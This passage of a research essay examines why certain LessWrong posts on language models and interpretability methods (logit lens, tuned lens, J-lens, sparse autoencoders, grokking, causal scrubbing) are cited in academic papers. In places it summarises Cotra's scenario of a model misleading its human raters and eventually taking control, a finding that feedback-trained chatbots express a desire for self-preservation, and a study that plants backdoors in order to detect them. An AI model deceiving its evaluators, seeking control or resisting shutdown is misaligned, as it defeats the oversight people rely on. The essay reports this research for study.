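Here L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is an error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. As N grows without limit, the second term disappears and the error approaches E + B/D^β, so beyond some point only more text helps.

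nostalgebraist applied this to existing large models and concluded that lack of text was holding them back more than lack of parameters. The post then asks how much usable text remains.

Researchers who want the formula will cite DeepMind's paper, which has both the formula and the experiments, and those who want an estimate of the remaining text will look for a paper that measured it. The post's remaining contribution is that it drew the conclusion early and clearly, which is useful to readers but rarely something a paper has to cite. The post has far more karma than Korbak's, probably because it made a hard result easy to understand.

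The narrow definition must therefore also require the post to be a better source for its claim than anything published before it. "Simulators" meets this condition reasonably well because it develops the idea much further than Chalmers's earlier remark did and gives it a different emphasis from the 2021 paper on multiverse generators.

Cotra's "Without specific countermeasures" describes an imagined company that trains a very capable model by having people rate its work on many kinds of task. Because the raters reward whatever looks good to them, a model that understands this can score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. Cotra argues that such a model would eventually have reason to take control.

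The post has a "no" for language models in the table because it is about a hypothetical future system. However, the training method it describes closely resembles the one companies use on chatbots, so another person might reasonably mark it "yes". A paper on deception in language models could open with "training on human feedback may teach models to mislead their evaluators" and cite Cotra.

A paper could also cite Cotra's post to explain why an existing finding matters. For example, Shanahan and colleagues mention that Perez and co-authors found that certain kinds of training on human feedback make chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Cotra's scenario gives a reason to worry about this finding, but the measurement does not depend on the scenario. Her post is thus more useful to such a paper than "AGI Ruin" would be, but less useful than a claim the paper tests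 directly. Researchers could also cite many other texts as motivation.

### Whether the trait only records timing

"Simulators" came out about three months before ChatGPT, and AI safety research grew very quickly afterwards. An obvious objection is that 2022 posts about language models were cited mainly because they happened to concern what researchers went on to study, and much less because of their content.

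The number of AI safety papers at major machine learning conferences has grown a lot. In one count, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, a category that excluded work on fairness, for example. The number rose from 48 in 2022 to 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, even though that year's NeurIPS had not yet taken place. About 95% of the 2,328 papers date from after 2022.

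These figures are approximate because the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is unclear, and a classifier that uses only abstracts will misplace some papers. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and reports, which make up much of the work in this field and include most of the papers mentioned here that cite "Simulators".

Growth in the number of safety papers cannot by itself explain why some of the seventeen posts are cited more than others, because all of them had the same growth. If every new safety paper were equally likely to cite "AGI Ruin" and "Simulators", both would have gained citations. But the growth was very uneven across subjects, so the objection has some merit. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 26 are on policy and governance and 8 on strategy and forecasting.

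Papers in those last two groups are the most likely to cite Grace's post and lc's, and together they make up about 1.5% of the total. A post on slowing down AI could be cited by all 34 of those papers and still have fewer citations than a moderately useful post on interpretability. The trait partly measures how many papers could cite a post.

The subject with that advantage also changes over time. janus points out that much early alignment theory was about agents because reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, looked like the likely route to advanced AI in the 2010s. A 2016 post about agents trained by reward would have been relevant to the systems researchers were studying then. So the trait is better understood as relevance to systems that researchers can run experiments on, which since 2022 have mostly been language models.

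Timing still leaves several things unexplained:

- "chinchilla's wild implications" came out in the same year as "Simulators" and had the same wave of interest ahead of it, but it gives a paper much less reason to cite it.
- The "logit lens" post, which interpretability researchers still cite, appeared more than two years before ChatGPT.
- janus mentions a very short LessWrong post from 2019, "Implications of GPT-2", as the earliest discussion known to janus of what would happen if training on prediction worked extremely well. It is not among the six earlier sources that Marks and colleagues name, even though it came out three years before "Simulators".

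The 2019 post was early and on the right subject, but it contained only a brief suggestion and no framework that a later paper could apply. Its absence from the list in Marks and colleagues is weak evidence, since they were citing sources on simulated characters and meant the list only as examples.

The rise of chatbots also made part of "Simulators" less accurate. According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, rewarding models for playing one stable, helpful character undermined some of the frameworks janus had developed for models trained only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues had also said it was unclear how far their description would hold for models trained with such rewards. The papers from 2026 use janus's idea for the first stage of training and add an account of how the Assistant emerges from it. Companies still begin by training a model to predict text, so researchers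 studying current chatbots have to explain the stage that the post describes.

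## Released code and reusable methods

While "Simulators" gave researchers a way to describe language models, other posts gave them a procedure to run on their own models. Researchers who use such a procedure in a paper have to say where it came from, and a reviewer who knows the field will notice if they don't. The clearest case is nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which introduced the "logit lens". It is too old for the 2022 set, but its use is easy to trace through six years of later papers.

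### How the logit lens works

A transformer works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its first step replaces each input token with a vector. In the largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist examined, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

The vectors then pass through 48 layers. A layer computes a correction from the current vector and those of the earlier tokens, and adds it to the current vector. The network therefore keeps a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

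h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the running vector when it reaches layer l, and F_l(h_l) is that layer's correction.

After the last layer, the network turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into a prediction about the next token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its final matrix, W_U, has one row for each. Multiplying W_U by the vector gives every token a score, or logit, which is high when the vector points in the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

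nostalgebraist applied this last step earlier. The running vector has 1,600 numbers at every layer, so the final matrix fits it anywhere:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The "norm" is a rescaling that GPT-2 performs before the final multiplication. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model's real output depends on h_l plus all the corrections that later layers add, and that the logit lens formula sets those corrections to zero.

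This invented example uses a running vector of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The prompt is "The capital of France is", and the rows of the final matrix are (2, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "London". A word's score is the product of the first numbers in its row and the running vector, plus the product of the second numbers. The example leaves out the rescaling, and the probabilities are rounded.

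| Point in the network | Running vector | Scores for the / Paris / London | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (1, 0) | 2 / 0 / 1 | 0.67 / 0.09 / 0.24 |
| Middle layer | (1, 1.5) | 2 / 3 / 2.5 | 0.19 / 0.51 / 0.31 |
| After the last layer | (0.5, 2) | 1 / 4 / 2.5 | 0.04 / 0.79 / 0.18 |

Only the last row is the network's actual output. The logit lens produces the first two rows, which show "Paris" overtaking "the" somewhere before the middle layer.

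nostalgebraist ran this on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The top guesses in the first few layers were sometimes nonsense. Then came words of roughly the right kind, and often the distribution was close to the final one well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess was at first "million" and later a comma (the real text has "billion").

Some results were harder to explain. When the text repeated a sentence about plasma almost word for word, the model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked first only in the last few layers.

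The trick could easily have failed because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same thing, and the final matrix would then produce gibberish from the middle layers. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. Each layer adds to the vector, so the easiest thing to learn is to leave the vector unchanged, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that other models will behave the same way, and some don't.

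### The notebook

The post linked to a Google Colab notebook, which readers could run in a web browser without installing anything or writing code. They could paste in a sentence and get a grid of GPT-2's top guesses, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The notebook could also plot the rank of the final answer at each layer, or the difference between each layer's distribution and the final one.

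In the comments, people used the notebook to settle questions. One reader asked how the layers would compare with the input instead of the output. nostalgebraist replied that changing one setting in the notebook would show this, then ran the plots and added a section to the post. Another reader asked how an instruction to end a sentence with a particular word affects the words before it, and nostalgebraist suggested trying it in the notebook.

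In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a second notebook, which covered models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and offered a variant of the lens for models on which the original worked badly. Belrose and colleagues cite nostalgebraist separately for 2020 and 2021. They credit the 2021 source with finding a failure on the GPT-Neo models and attempting a fix, which matches this notebook. If they are citing the notebook, the code received its own citation.

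A commenter on the logit lens post pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier Google language model, that had used essentially the same technique a few months before, and suggested citing both the paper and the post. The commenter also guessed that the post was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature, but had no figures to support this. Being first clearly didn't decide which one got the credit. The post had a notebook, a catchy label and a subject, GPT, that many more researchers were about to study, and there is no good way to separate the effects of these advantages.

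### Using the lens and correcting it

Some papers simply run the logit lens. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Kongmanee used the logit lens to check at each layer whether the correct token was the top prediction, and measured the number of layers between the first correct prediction and the point where the prediction stopped changing.

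Averaged over ten runs, this gap was larger when the relevant document was in the middle than when it came first or last. The study is small and uses an old model, but it takes its measurements with the logit lens, so Kongmanee could hardly have written the paper without citing the post.

Belrose and colleagues wanted to replace the logit lens, which gave them even more reason to discuss it. They found three problems.

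The logit lens fails on some models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even with nostalgebraist's fix. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other openly released models, its top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

The lens was also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large amount of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output. They measured the gap between the two averages in bits, where zero means they are identical. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the outputs of a small and a much larger Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

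Finally, the hidden vectors drift, because the further apart two layers are, the more differently they represent information. In the three-word example, if an early layer stores "Paris" in the first number instead of the second, the running vector is (1.5, 0), and the logit lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "Paris" a score of 0. Swapping the two numbers before applying the final matrix reverses these scores, which gives the correct reading.

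The tuned lens learns a correction of this kind for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l changes the coordinates and the vector b_l shifts the result. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues initialized every A_l as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so before training the tuned lens is practically the same as the logit lens.

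They tested both lenses on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using a random sample of 16.4 million tokens for each. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a lens gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 means the prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had consistently much lower perplexity and far less bias. They also deleted the directions in the hidden vectors that most affected the lens's predictions, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output.

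The serious correction by Belrose and colleagues helped *interpreting GPT* get cited, because anyone who proposes a better lens has to describe the old one and measure the improvement against it. They also released their code, so later researchers could easily run both lenses. *interpreting GPT* remained the reference for the simpler version, which works reasonably well on GPT-2 and needs no training.

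### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced another lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and described it as a refinement of the logit lens. The J-lens is meant to read the words a model is disposed to produce now or later in the text, whereas the earlier lenses mainly estimate the next token.

The method starts with a small change to the running vector at layer l. This change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

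J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

JLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the second formula is the logit lens. The tuned lens also multiplies the vector by a matrix, but it learns that matrix by imitating the final output. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Gurnee and colleagues object that this makes the tuned lens skip ahead to the answer. For example, if someone asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a researcher would like to see "heart" in the middle layers, but the tuned lens may already show "four".

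Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. The J-lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model and that the basic method finds only concepts that fit in a single token. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the most informative layers in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

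Another group, Petrowitsch and colleagues, soon used the J-lens alongside the logit lens to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They planted several in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, then decoded the difference between the altered and original weights into ranked lists of words. A good method should put the backdoor's subject near the top.

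The J-lens improved the median rank across layers over the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when all the layers were combined, because it moved the same unrelated words up the ranking in many layers. A refinement, the J++-lens, improved the combined result in all 12 settings. The logit lens was still the baseline in this comparison six years after the post.

A LessWrong user who described themselves as a beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, using 60 test prompts and checking how highly each lens ranked the model's final choice of next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and won at only 1 of 23 layers of the medium one, by a rank of 220 to 221. It also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, a task that should suit it better.

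The user confirmed that setting J_l to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and a separate numerical check of the Jacobians found almost no error. However, the first fit used only 30 text sequences, compared with the thousand prompts in the original paper, and a refit with 150 didn't help. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little room for improvement.

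This is decent evidence that the J-lens is a poor choice for very small models, at least for predicting tokens, but much weaker evidence about models like Sonnet 4.5. *J-Space*, a walk-through on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small J-lens example on an open model, but one example isn't enough to show how well the method works in general.

### Public code and short methods

Having public code is easy to confuse with having a method short enough for a competent programmer to rewrite from its description. *interpreting GPT* had both, so it can't show which mattered more, but its later history gives some hints.

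nostalgebraist's notebook depended on Hugging Face's transformers library, and a commenter reported that changes to the library were affecting it. This did little harm to the method, which Kongmanee and Belrose et al. each state in one line. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), a page for a university course, explains the method in a paragraph and links to another notebook that compares it with the tuned lens, so a student can learn and run the logit lens without opening the original notebook.

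The J-lens also has a short formula, but it leaves out decisions that affect the result. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the formula averages over later positions, while the reference code adds them up. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where the vectors are atypical. Someone working only from the formula could easily skip no positions, which in the GPT-2 test gave the J-lens an average rank of 8,320 in the early layers. Skipping 16 positions improved the rank to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408.

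Fitting a J-lens also takes a lot of computation, because each prompt needs a backward pass through the network for every number in the vector. Public code and ready-made matrices save other researchers much more work here than they would for the logit lens:

- *Silent Dissent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that give in to a majority, uses ready-made lenses from Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, for its Qwen and Llama models. For its Gemma model it uses a newly fitted lens, made with a rewritten version of the code that matches the original to eight decimal places.
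- *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) relies on the original code and comes with a modified copy of that code and its own fitted lenses. It applies the same procedure with the logit lens, which needs no fitting.

Public code probably matters a good deal for a method like the J-lens. A one-line method can spread without released code, although a notebook helps convince the first readers that the method works.

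### Whether working code goes with more citations

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question with more data. It compared 31 papers from November 2022 to November 2024 that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety of language models with 382 other papers on the same subjects. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads) and hallucination.

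Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code on the same server, with a four-hour limit, which took more than 220 person-hours in total. About 68% of the benchmarks had scripts that ran, but only 39% ran without modification.

Chu and colleagues then compared citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Benchmarks whose code ran had significantly more than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004, the probability of a difference at least that large if code made no difference). Compared with the same group, benchmarks whose code ran without modification also had significantly more (p = 0.005), but those whose code needed fixing did not differ significantly. The link between citations and having code and data available was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.058). Measures of how well the code was written had no significant link with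 citations.

The groups are very small. The percentages imply about 21 benchmarks with code that ran, 3 with code that didn't and 7 with no code to run, so the main result depends heavily on those seven. The gap between p = 0.004 and p = 0.058 is also weak evidence that working code matters more than available code, since a few more papers could change either result.

Citations were strongly linked to author reputation, with a correlation of 0.71 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between citations per day and the highest h-index among a paper's authors. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Chu and colleagues stress that none of this shows causation. Well-known researchers may do better work, attract more attention or both. A team that produces working code may also be more careful in other ways.

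The study is about benchmarks, which people publish for others to run, so working code matters a great deal. It may matter much less for a post whose main contribution is an argument or an observation. The result does fit the history of the logit lens, since nostalgebraist's notebook worked and took readers little effort to use.

### A post with good code and few citations

Good code doesn't guarantee citations. The best example in the 2022 set is "The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable", which Beren Millidge and Sid Black published in November 2022 while working at Conjecture. It has a notebook and a GitHub repository with the code and data, and its method is short enough to reimplement from a one-paragraph description.

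The post applies the logit lens's final matrix to the network's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training. Millidge and Black split the weight matrices in each layer using singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix stretches a vector along each one. They then multiplied the strongest directions by the final matrix to get a list of words for each.

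Many of these lists made sense in GPT-2 medium. One attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) had directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Random matrices did not produce such patterns.

Millidge and Black also spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand and reported that roughly 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were interpretable. Deleting a direction mostly affected the model's scores for related words.

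The post has only 12 pingbacks and no entry in the interpretability survey, but Belrose and colleagues cite it as "Millidge and Black (2022)" in a sentence that also credits two papers for using the logit lens to read weights. Two later papers also use singular value decomposition, but the technique is so old that this is no evidence that either drew on the post. *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025) splits attention heads and other components into singular directions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) applies the decomposition to weights as an alternative to methods that need extra training.

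*interpreting GPT*, by contrast, lists more than sixty pingbacks, some of them from comments, dated from September 2020 to July 2026. It was published more than two years earlier, but that isn't the only reason for the difference.

The logit lens and weight decomposition answer different questions. The logit lens shows what happens inside a model on a particular sentence, so anyone with a puzzling output can try it. A decomposition of the weights lists what a component could respond to across all inputs, but doesn't show what it does on a particular one. Millidge and Black acknowledged this limitation in their post, and noted that reading the weights takes little compute and doesn't require running the model on any text. An auditor might value that, but most papers start with a particular behaviour to explain.

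The logit lens is also easier to compare with later methods. It gives probabilities, so Belrose and colleagues could show that their method's probabilities were better. The singular value post mostly gives lists of words and a judgement about whether each list makes sense, so a later method has no clear score to beat. Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the directions, but its labels differed from theirs on how quickly the weaker directions became meaningless, which they called a major inconsistency.

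Millidge and Black credited an earlier paper with the idea of turning weights into words, although they thought its main examples were cherry-picked. A researcher who needs a source for the idea can cite that paper or a similar one. Petrowitsch and colleagues introduce the idea by crediting one work on the output vectors of a type of layer and another on interpreting parameters more generally. Their method decodes the singular vectors of a weight difference into words, which is very close to what the post did.

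Researchers also gained an alternative to the decomposition. Two readers pointed out that it can return no more directions than the matrix has dimensions, while a network may store many more concepts than that. One of them suggested sparse coding instead, and Millidge and Black replied that they were already working on it. Sparse autoencoders, a related method without this limit, became a common tool for finding interpretable directions inside a model.

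## Quantitative experiments

A post has quantitative experiments if it reports measurements that other people can repeat, extend or dispute. Millidge and Black's singular value post barely qualifies, because its main measurement, the share of directions that made sense, depends on the judgement of the two people who labelled them.

Quoting numbers or giving a striking example doesn't make a post a quantitative experiment. DeepMind measured the figures in "chinchilla's wild implications", so anyone who doubts them will argue with DeepMind. One odd answer from a chatbot shows that it can give that answer, but not how often it does, and a hundred normal answers wouldn't disprove that.

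### Recovering features from superposition

Researchers call the things a network represents "features". In *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a language model produces the word "prince" because its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, equal 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations.

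*A is for Absorption* (2024) explains that a network can represent far more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it makes a single neuron respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read features off individual neurons. Superposition works because only a few features are active at once.

Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, uses this sparsity to recover the features. In a simple case, a space has three dimensions and three hidden features, and every data point combines exactly two of the features. All the points then lie on three planes, and the features are the lines where pairs of planes meet. Real networks are harder because they have more features than dimensions.

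The three researchers first made toy data whose true features they knew. For these features, they chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They built each data point from about five of them, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that copies its input through a middle layer while using as little of that layer as possible:

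c = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

L = (1/h)·‖x − D·c‖² + (α/J)·Σ|c_j|

Here x is a data point with h = 256 numbers. The first line turns x into a list c of J strengths, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. D is a "dictionary" of J candidate directions, and D·c is the attempted copy of x. The first part of the loss L penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises large or numerous strengths. The constant α sets the balance between the two penalties.

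Nothing in this loss rewards the autoencoder for finding the true directions. Sharkey and his co-authors thought it might copy the data well using the wrong ones, so they measured recovery separately:

MMCS = (1/G)·Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

This score is the average cosine similarity between each of the G true features F_g and its most similar dictionary entry D_j. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For example, if two true features had best matches of 1.0 and 0.6, the score would be 0.8.

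The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the number of true features worked nearly as well but needed a larger α. When α was too small, the autoencoder reconstructed its input well but learned the wrong directions, so good reconstruction alone does not show that an autoencoder has found the features.

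The true features of a real model are unknown, so they also looked for indirect signs of success. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since dictionaries that found the true features should match, while those that missed them could differ in many ways. In a language model with 31 million parameters, the agreement score never exceeded about 0.4. Every entry was used, even in a dictionary of 102,400. Taken literally, this would mean that the model stored over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, but they warned readers not to rely on that result. They also worried that the method might take more compute than training the largest models.

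So the post had a clear result on invented data and an inconclusive one on a language model. Other researchers still had plenty to work with:

- **Repeating it.** *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduced the toy result and released code, because the original code was proprietary. It also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. The sparse autoencoder post therefore gets a "no" for code in place of its question mark, but it gave the sizes, the loss and the training settings, which were enough for others to rebuild the experiment.
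- **Extending it.** Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to the activations of real language models and used an automated score for how interpretable each feature was. Sharkey is a co-author, and the heading of the paper's method section is almost the title of the post.
- **Finding its limits.** Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an autoencoder with fewer entries than there are true features merges features that tend to occur together. They think both conditions almost certainly hold in large language models.

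The finding by Chanin and colleagues is consistent with the toy result, which concerned dictionaries at least as large as the number of true features. Sharkey and his co-authors had predicted that a dictionary that was too small would learn combinations of correlated features. Because they reported the dictionary sizes, readers can easily see how the two results fit together.

Readers could also find faults in the method without running experiments. In one comment, a reader imagined an autoencoder that has to reproduce the number 2, with a penalty equal to its output x. Its loss is (x − 2)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5, so the penalty makes the output too low.

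Later papers still cite the post itself. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites it, together with two papers from 2023, for the usual practice of training one autoencoder on the activations of one layer. One of those two papers is an earlier version of the follow-up by Huben and colleagues.

The 2025 paper also resembles an experiment suggested by a commenter on the post, who proposed running the method on data with few or no real features and looking for false positives. A randomly initialised transformer hasn't learned anything, so if an autoencoder finds interpretable features in one, finding them in a trained model is weaker evidence about what training taught the model.

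Anthropic's researchers were developing the same method at the time, and one of them wrote in the comments that the work was very similar to theirs. In their 2023 paper, they acknowledged the interim reports but referred readers to the finished manuscript that came out of them. An interim report with a clear experiment can therefore get credit as part of a line of work, even if readers now learn the method from another source.

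### How a small network learned modular addition

Neel Nanda's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* has stronger results than the sparse autoencoder post, but researchers almost always cite the paper that followed instead.

The task was to add two numbers and wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, for 40,000 passes through the data, and tested it on the rest.

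In the first thousand passes, the network memorised the training sums, and its error on the unseen ones got worse. That error stayed high for thousands of passes, then dropped suddenly between about passes 9,000 and 13,000. OpenAI researchers had discovered this kind of delayed improvement and called it grokking.

Nanda took the trained network apart and found that it added the numbers as angles on a circle:

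1. It converts each input into waves, cos(wx), sin(wx), cos(wy) and sin(wy), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It multiplies pairs of these and combines the products with the standard formulas for adding angles: cos(wx)·cos(wy) − sin(wx)·sin(wy) gives cos(w(x+y)), while sin(wx)·cos(wy) + cos(wx)·sin(wy) gives sin(w(x+y)).
3. It gives each possible answer z a score proportional to cos(w(x+y−z)), which is highest when z is the correct answer.

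The wrap-around happens automatically, because 120 steps of 1/113 of a circle end at the same point as 7 steps. But with a single value of k, the highest scores are very close together. For 100 + 20 and k = 1, the correct answer 7 scores 1 and the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998. The network widened this gap by using five frequencies at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 7 would score 5 and 8 would score about −2.

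The network learned this algorithm without Nanda choosing it or knowing about it in advance. To check it, he approximated the network's scores by a weighted sum of the five cosines, which explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's scores with this formula lowered the error from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the output that the formula left out was making the network's answers slightly worse.

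He also measured when the algorithm appeared. He removed the cosine and sine terms of x + y from the scores and recomputed the error on the training sums, a measure he called excluded loss. This would barely affect a network that had only memorised the sums. The excluded loss rose smoothly from about pass 1,000, long before the network did well on unseen sums. So the algorithm developed gradually, and the sudden improvement came only once the algorithm was strong enough and most of the memorisation was gone.

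Nanda proposed more generally that larger models are full of such sudden changes, which average out into smooth training curves, but he called this speculative. One commenter argued that the jumps were a side effect of AdamW, the training algorithm Nanda used, but withdrew the argument after running a small experiment.

The post included instructions for citing it, but it now opens by directing readers to an updated version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. The paper appeared in January 2023 and was presented at the ICLR conference that year. Nanda later wrote that peer review had made the work "more citable", and that Lawrence Chan had done almost all of the work to turn it into an academic paper.

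The interpretability survey cites the paper but not the post. *'grokking (NN)' directory*, a reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, lists the paper alongside many later studies of grokking. One of them, "The Clock and the Pizza", found that small changes in the training setup can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task. Another, "A Toy Model of Universality", studied how networks learn related mathematical operations.

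Between August 2022 and January 2023, the post was the only source to cite for Nanda's result. The paper that followed presented the same experiments more clearly, so there was little reason to cite the post as well. A citation count of zero for the post would be a very poor measure of how much the experiments mattered.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing posts give researchers a way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. According to *Causal Scrubbing*, any such explanation implies that some activations inside the network are interchangeable. If swapping them makes the network perform worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

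The procedure starts with two diagrams, one of the network's actual computations and one of the explanation, with a statement of which parts correspond. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick an input from the data.
2. For each part of the network that matters according to the explanation, pick a random second input for which the explanation gives that part the same value. Use the activation from the second input.
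3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, and so on back to the start.
4. For each part that is irrelevant according to the explanation, use the activation from any random input.
5. Repeat this over many inputs and compare the network's average error with its original error.

Redwood tried the method on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a model that checks whether a sequence of brackets balances. A simplified, invented version of the bracket task shows what the swaps do. Suppose the input is "(())", which balances, and someone explains the network as follows:

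| Part of the network | Its role in the explanation | Activation taken from | Does that sequence balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | tests whether there are equally many "(" and ")" | ")()(" | no |
| B | tests that no ")" comes before its "(" | "(()" | no |
| C | irrelevant | "))(" | no |

The sequence ")()(" has two brackets of each kind, as "(())" does, so part A should give the same result for both. No bracket closes too early in "(()", which is also true of "(())". If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "balanced", even though none of the three sequences that supplied its activations is balanced.

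The score is the percentage of loss recovered:

score = 100 × (L_random − L_swapped) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal average error, L_swapped is its error after the swaps, and L_random is its error when the correct answers are shuffled among its outputs. If these are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1, the score is 100 × (1.1 − 0.3) / (1.1 − 0.1) = 80%. An explanation in which the input is unrelated to the output scores 0. The score can go below 0 or above 100, so it isn't a true percentage.

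Before this, researchers often tested whether a part of a network mattered by setting its activation to zero or to its average. The Redwood team gave an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a network normally uses parts M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 whenever M2's output is zero. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback, so the network still performs well and M2 looks irrelevant. Swapping in M2's activation from another input doesn't trigger the fallback, so the error rises, correctly showing that M2 matters.

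The team acknowledged that the score has weaknesses. It does not favour detailed explanations, so a useless one, such as a lookup table of all the network's outputs, can score well. The method also leaves open whether all the irrelevant parts should take their activations from the same random input or from different ones. The team treats the two options as different hypotheses, so two researchers who describe the same explanation in words might get different scores for it.

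Other researchers can use the causal scrubbing score on their own explanations or argue that it measures the wrong thing, and either way they have to refer to the method. The interpretability survey cites it, but two of the survey's authors worked on the project. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats causal scrubbing as one of several methods that fit into a single mathematical theory of explaining networks. This is better evidence of outside interest because it comes from a different group with its own theory.

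Causal scrubbing was published only as posts, so researchers had no later paper to cite instead. Lawrence Chan published the main post and also wrote up the grokking paper, so a lack of know-how in writing for conferences can't explain the difference.

### Measurements and observations in "Mysteries of mode collapse"

janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* in November 2022, also while at Conjecture. It compares OpenAI's original GPT-3 model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a version with further training, and reports that the second keeps returning to the same few answers.

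In the experiments that come closest to a measurement, the models had to name a random number. Most of the rest consists of samples, interpretation and some second-hand evidence. One memorable anecdote concerns a model that OpenAI had trained too hard to produce positive text, and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party, but it includes no rate that readers could check.

Readers could at least repeat the random number test. One tried it on the next model, text-davinci-003, and found its choices much closer to those of the original davinci. The same reader couldn't reproduce some of the other examples because the newer model responded to the prompts differently.

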